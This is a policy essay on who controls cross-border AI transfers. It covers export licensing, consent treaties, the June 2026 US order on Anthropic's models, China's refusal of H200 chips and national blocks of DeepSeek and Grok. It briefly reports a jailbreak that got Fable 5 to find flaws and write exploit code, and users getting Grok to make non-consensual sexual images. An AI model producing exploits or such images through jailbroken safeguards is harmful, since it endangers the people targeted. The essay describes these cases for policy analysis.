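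The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump ordered in July 2025, treats recipient governments more like customers. The Commerce Department invites groups of companies to propose packages of chips, models, security measures and applications for particular countries. Selected packages can receive diplomatic and financial support, but the companies must still comply with US export controls. A government can decline to buy, though bundling could make that harder, since one that wanted the chips but distrusted the model might have to negotiate over both.

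Pax Silica, a US-led group that aims to secure the supply chains behind AI, looks more like joint control. The United States signed the group's founding declaration on 12 December 2025 with Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and Britain (Hudson Institute, 2026). Qatar and the UAE followed. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counts 25 signatories by August 2026. They include the EU, on whose behalf the European Commission signed in June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

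The *Pax Silica Declaration* opens with a commitment to "mutual prosperity, technological progress, and economic security". In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean reports criticism that the initiative is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. Bean still considers it the best placed of the existing groups.

A separate statement on AI, which 35 countries had signed by August, weighs against recipient control. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI. The statement could be cited against a government that wanted to hold back a foreign chatbot until its own experts had tested it.

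In November 2026 ten governments signed another text, the San Francisco Declaration, to combat the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive AI technology. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, lists the signatories as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and Britain. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that the declaration sets up five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions. There are also plans for a $250 million fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) questions how the governments will pay for these commitments and monitor them.

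Singapore's experience shows that membership in Pax Silica brings little control over American licences. Singapore was a founding signatory and had signed the San Francisco Declaration by 16 November. Three days later, BIS began requiring licences for advanced chips sent there. The working groups may in time give Singapore a better chance to argue its case, but so far it has about as much say over the licences as Malaysia, which is not among the ten signatories.

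### What two vetoes would cost

Washington could turn these arrangements into dual authorisation fairly easily. BIS could require an import certificate from the Malaysian government before licensing the 1,000 H200s that the Malaysian company wants. Malaysia could look at the data centre's demand for water and electricity before signing. Once the chips arrived, Malaysia would confirm the number to BIS, which would help BIS notice diversion.

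The company would wait longer. If Malaysia took 60 days and BIS took 90, the two decisions would take 150 days one after the other, or 90 if both governments started at once. The drugs and firearms treaties require the slower order because the exporting state has to see the import document first.

Requiring both states to agree would also cause more applications to fail. If each government approved nine applications in ten and their decisions were unrelated, 81 in 100 would pass both, and the refusal rate would rise from 10 per cent to 19. The real increase would probably be smaller, because both governments would tend to reject the same suspicious buyers.

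Supporters can reply that the system is meant to produce some of these extra refusals, such as when Malaysia turns down a data centre because the local reservoir cannot supply enough water. The reply is weaker when a government uses its veto to extract a bribe or a trade concession, and dual authorisation gives two governments that opportunity instead of one. Requiring governments to meet deadlines and publish their reasons would make such abuse easier to spot, although a supplier state would not want to publish intelligence about a buyer.

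Delay can also do harm. After an earthquake, the officials who issue import certificates for morphine may be unreachable when hospitals urgently need it. In 1996 the World Health Organization published guidelines under which exporting countries could send such medicines in an emergency without waiting for the certificate. An AI treaty might need a similar exception, such as one for an urgent security update to a model that hospitals already use.

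For routine trade, governments can approve many shipments at once. Under the Minamata Convention, a country can file a general consent, with conditions, and revoke it at any time. CoCom's members did something similar. In COCOM's *Memorandum from the United States Delegation on the IC/DV Procedure* (1959), American officials said they accepted certificates from other members that covered unlimited quantities for six months. They tracked the licences issued against each certificate and did not think this weakened controls. A committee of members wanted to use such certificates more widely, but only for regular trade between companies that their governments fully trusted.

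Malaysia could give standing approval for a fixed amount of computing power for one data centre over six months, and Kenya could do the same for a chatbot and its minor updates. Standing approvals suit products that change slowly, because officials look less closely at each transfer. A chatbot that gains new abilities every few months is a poor candidate unless the approval lapses whenever it gains them.

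Many governments' more basic complaint is that they cannot get enough chips. Defenders of dual authorisation have to concede that a second veto does not help with this, since it lets a recipient refuse a transfer but does not oblige the supplier to approve one. A country that wants more computing power would have to negotiate a promise of supply separately, as the UAE did.

Requiring both states to agree does not give third states a say. If the United States and the UAE both approve a data centre, and criminals then use it to attack banks in Kenya, Kenya will have had no part in the approval. The drugs and firearms treaties give transit states a role, but only because the goods cross their territory.

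The best reply is that a treaty can set limits that the two governments cannot waive. The Single Convention does this with its ceiling on quantities, and the Minamata Convention with its list of permitted uses. Mercury is a close parallel because it drifts through the air to countries that had no part in the sale. But the treaty as adopted restricts the use of mercury in small-scale gold mining without banning it. According to the Minamata Convention's website, such mining still releases an estimated 1,400 to 2,800 tonnes of mercury a year into air, water and soil. Third states get only as much protection as the other governments are willing to write into the limits, and AI has no agreed limits yet.

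## Whom each model protects and whom it leaves out

Third states have little protection because few drafters wrote their interests into the rules. The legal texts leave out other people too. Congress built the US Export Control Reform Act of 2018 around American interests. Officials may restrict an export if it would add to another country's military power at the expense of US national security, or if the restriction would significantly further US foreign policy, which includes protecting human rights. They must also consider the effect on the American economy, but need not consider the effect on the buyer's.

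The governments that drafted the consent treaties were mostly thinking of people who live near the imported product. The Rotterdam Convention's aim is to protect "human health and the environment", and the Basel Convention's is very similar. The Cartagena Protocol is mainly about biological diversity, though it also takes account of human health. None of the three protects the exporting state's security. Rotterdam does not apply to chemical weapons, which are covered by a separate treaty.

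| Who could be harmed | Export licensing | Recipient consent |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier state | Central aim | Empty |
| The recipient's population | Only through US foreign policy, which includes human rights | Central aim |
| The recipient's economy | Empty in US law; Wassenaar members promise not to impede civilian trade | Narrow: under Cartagena, importers may weigh some economic effects of losing biodiversity |
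| Third states | Protected if the supplier counts their security among its own interests | Nearly empty: Basel covers transit states, and Cartagena requires warnings if organisms spread across a border by accident |

The gaps matter most for people whose own government does not make the decision. Kenyan ministers deciding on an import will think about Kenyan farmers' incomes whether or not a treaty mentions them. A licensing officer in Washington is not used to thinking about those farmers, so the officer may never consider an interest that Congress left out of the law.

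The human rights entry covers a harm that recipient consent cannot address. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted chip exports to China, it gave mass surveillance as one of its reasons. A right of consent would not help the people under surveillance, because the government watching them would be the one to give it.

The table covers harm from technology that arrives, but people can also suffer when a technology doesn't reach them. In June 2026, for example, a US order cut foreign users off from two AI models that some of them wanted to use to defend against hackers.

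### The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, particularly hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Anthropic's strongest models so that they can find and fix software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 was better at finding and exploiting such flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

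At 5.21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, the company received a letter from the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model. A Bloomberg report on the letter, carried by News Times (2026), describes threats of criminal and civil penalties. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) says the Commerce Department gave the company 90 minutes to comply.

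The order covered foreigners inside the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Fortune (2026) reported that late that evening the company disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public, worldwide | A small number of Glasswing partners |
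| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | US organisations that the government had approved |
| 1 July | The public, worldwide | A set of US organisations, with talks under way about partners abroad |

### The legal basis

Lutnick used an *is-informed letter*, which lets BIS tell a single company that it needs a licence for particular transactions without publishing a rule. BIS had sent such letters to Nvidia about chips for China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter to Anthropic. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which BIS can use when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such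 as China and Russia.

The second ground, concern about foreign military intelligence, fits the order badly because Lutnick's requirement applied to a Canadian accountant as much as to a Chinese intelligence officer. Mayer Brown thinks officials had a factual basis for the concern, given what the models could reportedly do, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

Commerce also had to treat the use of a model as an export. US rules already treat a company's release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a *deemed export*. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that sending a prompt and reading the answer is probably not a release, because the user never sees the model's weights, design or source code. BIS had long held that remote access was generally not an export.

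The government's best answer may be that a user can copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In this process, called *distillation*, the user asks the model an enormous number of questions and trains another model on the replies. The Harvard essay counters by comparing models to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from its machine-readable version, yet US rules do not count giving a foreigner that version as a deemed export.

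Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never decide whether it had. When BIS dealt with rented computing power in November, it controlled the chips rather than relying on the June theory.

### Contested reasons

Lutnick's letter contained no specific reason for the order. Anthropic learned that officials had seen a report by Amazon researchers who had found a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration held that Anthropic had not responded seriously to Amazon's concerns.

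Anthropic called the findings minor in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) and said that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases by leading developers. It later tested eight other models on the exploit from the report, and all eight could reproduce it, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Keeping Fable 5 from foreigners therefore could not have denied China the ability to do that particular task.

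There may have been another reason. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions reporting that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. The account had a single source, and Anthropic said that officials had never raised the matter with it.

Hoefer sees two possible tests behind such an order, and Commerce never made clear which it was using. A government can ask whether a model adds to what adversaries can already do with other tools. Under this test, Anthropic's comparison counts heavily against the order. Or a government can restrict any model with a sufficiently dangerous ability, even if other models have it too. The first test avoids pointless restrictions, but officials need detailed, current knowledge of the world's models to apply it. The second is easier to apply, and Hoefer takes it seriously because nobody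 can take back an ability once it has spread, but it would restrict nearly every leading model.

### How the order ended

On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of named organisations without a licence. He had decided that suitable safeguards were in place, and he kept the right to change the list at any time. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that every organisation on the first list was American. The permission also covered their foreign employees. A Canadian engineer at an approved American power company could therefore use the model, but engineers at a power company in Canada could not.

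Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that detects dangerous requests. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. Anthropic also promised the US government early access to future models, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5 before its release, but Anthropic made its 30 June promises only to the US government.

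Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the result as a fragile truce between the company and the administration. The two had been in dispute since earlier in the year, when the US defence department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. No public evidence shows that this dispute caused the order, but foreign customers would have had no way to know whether it did.

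The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 models to trusted partners at first. CNBC's sources, cited in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, said that by July Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for the lists of partners who could use their strongest models for cyber defence. A White House official replied that participation was voluntary and that the government did not approve releases.

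### When refusal does the harm

A hospital in Lyon runs software with undiscovered flaws. Its security staff could use Mythos 5 to find and repair them before criminals do. If the US government withholds the model, the flaws remain, and criminals can keep looking for them with whatever tools they have. Keeping the model from potential attackers may make the United States safer, but it also leaves the hospital more exposed, and US law does not require officials to weigh that risk.

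Something similar happened to the European Union. Chatham House reports that after weeks of negotiations, Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, and that the EU lost it days later. The order also cut off cyber defenders in other partner countries. Axios writes that the loss "stunted" allies' cyber capabilities.

The direct damage was probably small. The two models had been out for three days when Anthropic disabled them, Fable 5 was back within three weeks, and the company's older models kept working throughout. Neither Axios nor Chatham House identifies an attack that Mythos 5 would have prevented. Anthropic's own defence also suggests the damage was small, since defenders could have found the flaws in Amazon's report with other models. Partners did lose Mythos 5 for the harder work that only it could do, and those abroad were still waiting for it after the American ones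 had it back.

Some of the benefit crosses borders. If an American company uses Mythos 5 to find a flaw in a widely used web browser, the browser's maker can send the fix to users everywhere. But nobody in the United States is likely to check the software that runs Estonia's health records. A longer refusal would leave countries most exposed in the systems they had built for themselves.

The supplier may also not fully want other countries to have strong defences. According to Chatham House, Anthropic engineers reportedly help the US National Security Agency use Mythos in operations against adversaries. A government that breaks into foreign computers has some reason to want flaws in common software left unfixed, even when its allies use that software too.

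Recipient consent would not have helped the hospital, because the EU wanted the model. To protect the hospital, the supplier would have to accept a further duty, such as weighing the harm a refusal would do to friendly states or consulting them before cutting off a service they already use.

### Objections from allies

When the White House announced the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič of the European Commission objected that it restricted chip sales to some EU countries. They argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk. The rule would have put Germany in the first tier and Poland and Portugal in the restricted second tier, so a company could not have moved advanced chips from Munich to Lisbon as freely as other goods.

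BIS described only broadly what a country had to do to move up a tier. A Polish minister could improve customs inspections but would have struggled to show that Polish companies would use AI to America's benefit. If the criteria had been clear, defenders of the tiers could fairly answer that EU members differ in how well they guard against diversion, and that the United States did not have to treat them alike just because they share a market.

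*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, makes a similar objection to how governments and companies now sort the users of AI models. RUSI accepts that there are good reasons to give vetted experts more access than the public. Its complaint is about who sets the tiers, whether they publish the criteria and what those who lose out can do about it. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, for example, American officials will use a classified threshold to decide which models they should see before release.

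The June order made the complaint more urgent. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesperson, told reporters that the order underlined "Europe's need for technological sovereignty". Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament who used to work for Meta, warned against relying on access that a foreign government can switch off overnight. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports both reactions and adds that Lutnick proposed privileged access for "trusted partners" at the G7 summit in June. Allies on such a list would fare better than they did on 12 June, but Washington would control the list and could remove a country as easily as Lutnick could remove a company from his.

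Some governments are looking for alternatives. The European Commission has announced measures for technological sovereignty, and a group of British companies plans a national model. RUSI also points to Singapore, whose national programme builds on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

### The UN resolutions on peaceful uses

China has taken a broader complaint to the UN General Assembly, which adopted resolution 76/234, on peaceful uses of technology, with 78 votes in favour on 24 December 2021. SIPRI records that China brought back revised versions, which received 94 votes in 2022 and 105 in 2024. The Assembly has since adopted a fourth, according to a Chinese news report, Yicai's *中国提交的决议再获高票通过* (4 December 2026).

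In the 2024 version of the UN General Assembly resolution *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security*, governments recognised the right of all states to take part in "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. They noted with concern "undue and increasing restrictions" on exports, especially to developing countries, and urged members to drop any that conflicted with their obligations. The resolution is not binding. It covers technology in general and nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but does not mention AI. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson connected it to AI in December 2026, speaking of a widening gap between rich and poor countries in AI and other technologies.

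In the November 2024 committee vote, 102 countries voted in favour, 53 voted against and 25 abstained. Malaysia, Kenya, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) voted yes. The United States, Britain, Japan and every EU member voted no, including Poland and Portugal, which learned of their second-tier status two months later. These two allies wanted a better place in the American system but did not reject supplier controls as such.

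Support for the resolution was also less uniform than it appears from the totals. The committee voted separately on the passage about undue restrictions and approved it by 87 votes to 53. Singapore, Brazil and the UAE abstained on that passage and then voted for the whole text. They seem to have wanted to endorse the principle of access without joining the criticism of Washington.

Supporters argue that poor countries need new technology to develop. The United Nations' *First Committee Considers Constraints on Dual-Use Technology Exports* records that Pakistan linked access to technology with pandemic recovery and climate change in the 2022 debate. Iran objected that small groups of countries had set up the export control regimes. Supporters can also cite the main treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which all recognise a right to exchange technology for peaceful purposes.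 Many developing countries think suppliers have not honoured that right. SIPRI points out that none of these treaties obliges a state to transfer anything.

The Czech representative, speaking for the EU in 2022, said the resolution set up a false choice between peaceful use and export controls. The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *United Nations General Assembly* statement explains that New Zealand voted no in 2024 because the text would undermine the control regimes. Some Western governments went further and called the resolution a response to the restrictions on China. They also objected to China's policy of using civilian technology to strengthen its army, which makes it hard for a supplier to tell a peaceful buyer from a military one.

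The two sides also disagree about whether controls hold back development. The EU said a report by the UN Secretary-General had found no evidence that existing controls were excessive. But that report consists largely of governments' own submissions, so the lack of evidence in it proves little. Western states also cite studies finding that countries that adopt export controls trade more in high technology. But countries with advanced industries have more reason to adopt controls, so causation may run the other way. SIPRI considers supply restrictions one obstacle among many and sanctions often more important.

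This evidence mostly predates the large-scale licensing of AI chips. Older dual-use controls affected a small part of most countries' trade, but the AI Diffusion Rule would have capped the main input to a whole industry in most of the world. Past studies would therefore have been a poor guide to its effects.

China is an awkward advocate for this cause because it restricts its own exports for political reasons. Even so, SIPRI concludes that the resolutions drew on real grievances among developing countries. These countries are mainly asking for more technology, and they disagree about who should govern AI. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that in November a draft on the UN's role in discussing civilian AI passed by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the United States and the EU objected.

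### What a licence does not check

Before Lutnick lifted the controls on Fable 5, officials spent two weeks examining only whether somebody could use the model for hacking. A Brazilian health regulator cannot learn from their findings whether it gives sound advice to a pregnant woman in Portuguese. A chip licence likewise provides no information about the services a data centre will run on the chips.

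The new classifier also slows down users abroad. Anthropic acknowledges that it flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. A software company in São Paulo will lose some time to these false alarms, although its government had no part in deciding how to balance safety and convenience.

One reply is that recipient states have product law for this. An exporter with a US licence must still obey the law of the country where it sells, just as a car sold in Brazil must meet Brazilian safety standards. Governments already apply such laws to AI. Italy, for example, has blocked chatbots under its data protection rules. The EU has gone furthest. Its AI Act lets the AI Office demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. RUSI contrasts these published powers with the secret threshold in the American executive order.

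On this view, the gap in licensing is a sensible division of labour. American officials are poor judges of Brazilian medicine, and Brazilians would probably not want them to decide. Brazil can set its own standard and change it when the technology changes, without negotiating a treaty. If licensing officers also tried to certify products for foreign consumers, they would work more slowly and might do both jobs badly.

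The reply works best for governments that can examine the AI they regulate. RUSI writes that AI companies are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access to their models because it is a regulator. The EU can press them because few companies want to lose its market, but a small country with the same law has less bargaining power.

Product law also does little to protect third states. A Brazilian regulator who tests a model on Brazilian patients is not checking whether criminals could use it against a bank in Uruguay.

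## Whether recipient states need a treaty to refuse AI

Brazil can keep a chatbot off its market without anyone's permission by passing a law, ordering internet providers to block the service and fining a company that ignores the order. A sceptic can therefore ask what a consent treaty would add to Brazil's powers. Supporters of a treaty answer that only strong states can enforce a refusal without the supplier's help.

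Trade law complicates the sceptic's point a little. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) generally may not ban imported goods, though they can make exceptions to protect health or essential security interests. A consent treaty might help a recipient defend a refusal, but probably not against a supplier that hasn't joined the treaty. In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the WTO about European delays in approving genetically modified crops. The panel ruled largely in their favour in 2006, and declined to take the Cartagena Protocol into account because not every WTO member had joined it.

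### China and the H200

China's handling of Nvidia's H200 is the clearest case of a state refusing AI hardware that its supplier was willing to sell. In January 2026 BIS moved to case-by-case review of H200 exports to China. The same month, Chinese customs authorities told customs agents that the chips could not enter the country, according to The Standard's *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*. Officials also called in Chinese technology companies and told them not to buy H200s unless necessary. One person briefed on the matter called it "basically a ban for now".

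Beijing soon loosened the ban. TRT World's *China approves first Nvidia H200 chip imports as Beijing recalibrates AI policy* (2026) reports that by 28 January Beijing had approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. But officials were still settling the conditions. A source cited in The Decoder's *China greenlights 400,000 Nvidia H200 chip imports for tech giants* said the terms were too restrictive and customers were not yet turning approvals into orders.

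US conditions also caused delay. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Chip Sale to ByteDance Subject to US Govt Conditions* (2026) reports that in early February Nvidia had not yet accepted a draft US requirement to vet its Chinese customers. As of 24 February, Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

By mid-May the US Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but no chips had arrived. According to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*, Beijing had told companies to pause their orders while the State Council, China's cabinet, pushed a security review of supply chains. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that month that the company did not know whether China would allow any imports.

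In July, Chinese officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy a limited number of Nvidia H200s if they explained how many they needed and why. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) puts the possible total at under 200,000, less than half the January figure. A week later Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that the quantity shipped so far was "trivial", according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026).

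ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s by the middle of August. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) adds that each had US clearance for up to 100,000 but that Beijing wanted them to keep the hardware outside the mainland. Regulators told companies they could ship chips to Hong Kong, which has its own customs border.

In early November about 600,000 H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong to enter the mainland, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, but Beijing had not approved bulk imports.

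On 17 November Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that she did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Beijing's resistance is one likely reason, but BIS had issued its new rule on data centres the day before and Nvidia had just changed its leadership, so these may also have contributed.

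### How many chips each government let through

The best figures for US licences come from records that BIS normally keeps confidential, which the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on 19 November. They show requests to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and approvals for more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026 and included chips made by Nvidia's rival AMD, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The total may be higher, since Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters in July that a unit of the telecoms company ZTE and two other Chinese firms had just received approval.

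The US government therefore approved about a quarter of what the companies asked for, and China openly admitted far less than that. If five companies each received 10,000 chips, the total would be 50,000, or less than 6 per cent of the number licensed. (Some more got in through intermediaries.)

The figure for Hong Kong is harder to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Kress said Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. The Institute for Progress cites a reported price of $27,000 per H200 for Chinese buyers:

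$2,400,000,000 ÷ $27,000 ≈ 89,000 chips

At the same price, 600,000 chips would cost about $16 billion. Kessler had said in July that hardly any had reached the mainland or Hong Kong, so earlier sales do not explain the difference. Distributors may hold chips that Nvidia does not count as sales to China, or the two anonymous sources may have overestimated the stockpile. Even if they overestimated it by a factor of five, it would still be far larger than the 50,000 chips in the example above.

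### Why China refused

Beijing's aims were unclear in January, but later reports mostly agree that it wanted to depend less on American technology and protect its own chipmakers. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), thinks Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia. Officials reportedly wanted companies to prefer Chinese processors for running models, even where they allowed H200s for training.

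Beijing also cited a cybersecurity risk. Its internet regulator had summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over possible "backdoors" in an earlier chip, the H20, though Nvidia denied there were any. But if Beijing mainly feared sabotage, it would have little reason to let ByteDance run the same American chips in Hong Kong. Keeping them outside the mainland makes more sense as a way to save mainland orders for Chinese manufacturers.

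The Rotterdam Convention covers dangers such as the poisoning of people who work near a chemical, and none of China's concerns about the H200 were of that kind. Under a trade-neutral rule like Rotterdam's, China would also have had to stop making comparable chips for its own use, which is the opposite of what it wanted. A consent treaty of the usual kind would therefore not have supported China's refusal of the H200, the most prominent refusal of AI technology so far.

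China did not need a treaty to refuse AI, nor did it have to persuade Washington to withhold any licences. It controls its own customs service, and the main buyers are large Chinese companies that cannot risk defying the government.

A treaty might have been more useful to the seller, because import decisions under the Rotterdam Convention are public. China made its policy through private meetings and unpublished instructions. Global Trade Alert's *China* (2026), an entry in a database of trade measures, could cite only news reports for the January approval. With a clear public answer, Nvidia and its customers would have known how many chips to send, although China might have been reluctant to give up the freedom to change its mind.

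### Blocking DeepSeek and Grok

An AI service does not pass through customs, so a government that wants to refuse one needs someone else to block it. Governments have restricted two popular chatbots without help from either supplier state. One was released by the Chinese company DeepSeek and became popular worldwide in January 2025. The other is Grok, which belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI and is built into the social network X.

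| Government | What it restricted | Ground | Who carried it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, January 2025 | DeepSeek's handling of Italian users' data | Privacy | The data protection authority, by an order to the company |
| South Korea, February 2025 | New downloads of DeepSeek's app | Privacy | DeepSeek, at the regulator's request |
| Australia and Taiwan, early 2025 | Government use of DeepSeek | Security | Government agencies |
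| Indonesia and Malaysia, January 2026 | Access to Grok | Sexual images of real people without their consent | National authorities and internet providers |

DeepSeek told the Italian authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority then ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. When a developer has no office in a country, the app stores may be the only large companies the regulator can reach. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content, leaving the two companies to decide whether to remove it.

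DeepSeek was more cooperative in South Korea. It admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean privacy law and suspended new downloads, though existing users could keep using the app. The regulator found that DeepSeek had sent data to companies in China and the United States without users' consent. Downloads resumed in late April 2025 after the company changed its privacy policy.

The Chinese government did not help enforce any of these restrictions. Its foreign ministry objected to them, accusing other countries of turning trade and technology into political issues.

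Privacy was a convenient ground for refusing DeepSeek because restricting the app dealt with the privacy problem while leaving the model available. The weights of DeepSeek's main model were public, so an Italian company could download them and run the model on its own computers without sending data to China. If Italy had thought the model itself was dangerous, for instance because it could help someone make a weapon, restricting the app would have done very little.

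The concern with Grok was that, around the new year of 2026, users were getting it to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexual images. The Malaysian communications regulator sent notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January. It judged that the companies' replies relied too heavily on users to report abuse. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia blocked it the next day.

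Malaysia restored access on 23 January after X introduced new safeguards. Indonesia restored it conditionally on 1 February, after X promised improvements in writing. Both governments got changes within a month without asking the US government for anything, which was much faster than a treaty procedure with a 270-day deadline would have been.

Britain's media regulator also opened an investigation into X on 12 January, and California's attorney general opened one into xAI two days later. X therefore had reasons to change Grok besides pressure from Indonesia and Malaysia. It is hard to tell how the company would have responded if Malaysia had been the only country to complain.

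### Conditions for entering the market

A government can also set conditions in advance, so that a service is unlawful until its provider meets them. China has done this since August 2023 for generative AI offered to the public. Services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. The rules apply to foreign services too. If one of them breaks the rules, China's internet regulator can have it blocked.

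As part of the assessment, a Chinese technical standard from 2024 requires the developer to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, which range from subversion of the state to discrimination and breaches of privacy. Reviewers then check at least 1,000 of the model's answers, and at least 90 per cent of those must be acceptable. By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 services.

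The grounds mix political control and consumer protection. China does not need American help to enforce the registration rules, because it already filters foreign internet traffic and can punish local partners. Alibaba's chairman confirmed in February 2025 that Apple was working with Alibaba on AI features for iPhones sold in China. But American developers also keep themselves out. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China and began blocking Chinese developers' access to its models in July 2024. The absence of American chatbots in China is therefore poor evidence of how well the rules work by themselves.

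The EU's AI Act sets different conditions, which it justifies on grounds of health, safety and fundamental rights. It bans some uses of AI, such as exploiting people's age or disability to manipulate them into serious harm. Developers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. For the most powerful models, they must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

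A developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it before putting a model on the EU market. This gives officials somebody to contact and hold to account, which Italy lacked when it confronted DeepSeek. Developers of open-weight models are exempt unless the model is in the most powerful group.

The Commission can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model and can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers do not depend on the developer's own government, but they have little effect on a company with no assets or paying customers in Europe.

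As written, both sets of rules treat domestic and foreign suppliers alike, so they would fit a trade-neutral treaty much better than the refusal of the H200 does. They also weaken the case for a treaty, because a country that can demand test results as a condition of entry does not need another government to supply them.

### What a consent treaty would add

These cases support the sceptic's view that recipient states can refuse AI without a treaty. Seven governments and the EU refused AI products or set terms for them on different grounds, and none had to rely on the supplier state. Other countries can also learn from published decisions without joining a treaty. A regulator in Ghana, for example, can read the Korean findings on DeepSeek.

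Most of the governments lacked advance information. Malaysia sent its first notice to X after the images had begun spreading, and Italy questioned DeepSeek only after the chatbot was in wide use. Under an AI treaty with Cartagena's rules on notice and accuracy, Kenya would learn about a product before it arrived, and an American company that gave Kenya false test results would be committing an offence in the United States. Kenya can pass a similar law itself, but it may be unable to punish a company with no staff or property there.

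The treaty could also place *a duty on the supplier state to enforce the refusal*, as Rotterdam does for listed chemicals. If Kenya refused Grok, the US government would have to make xAI turn Kenyan users away. xAI could check internet addresses, and also payment details and phone numbers, which a Kenyan internet provider cannot see. AI developers already exclude whole countries from their services. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models also showed how quickly the US government can cut off foreign users, although the order's legal basis was doubtful.

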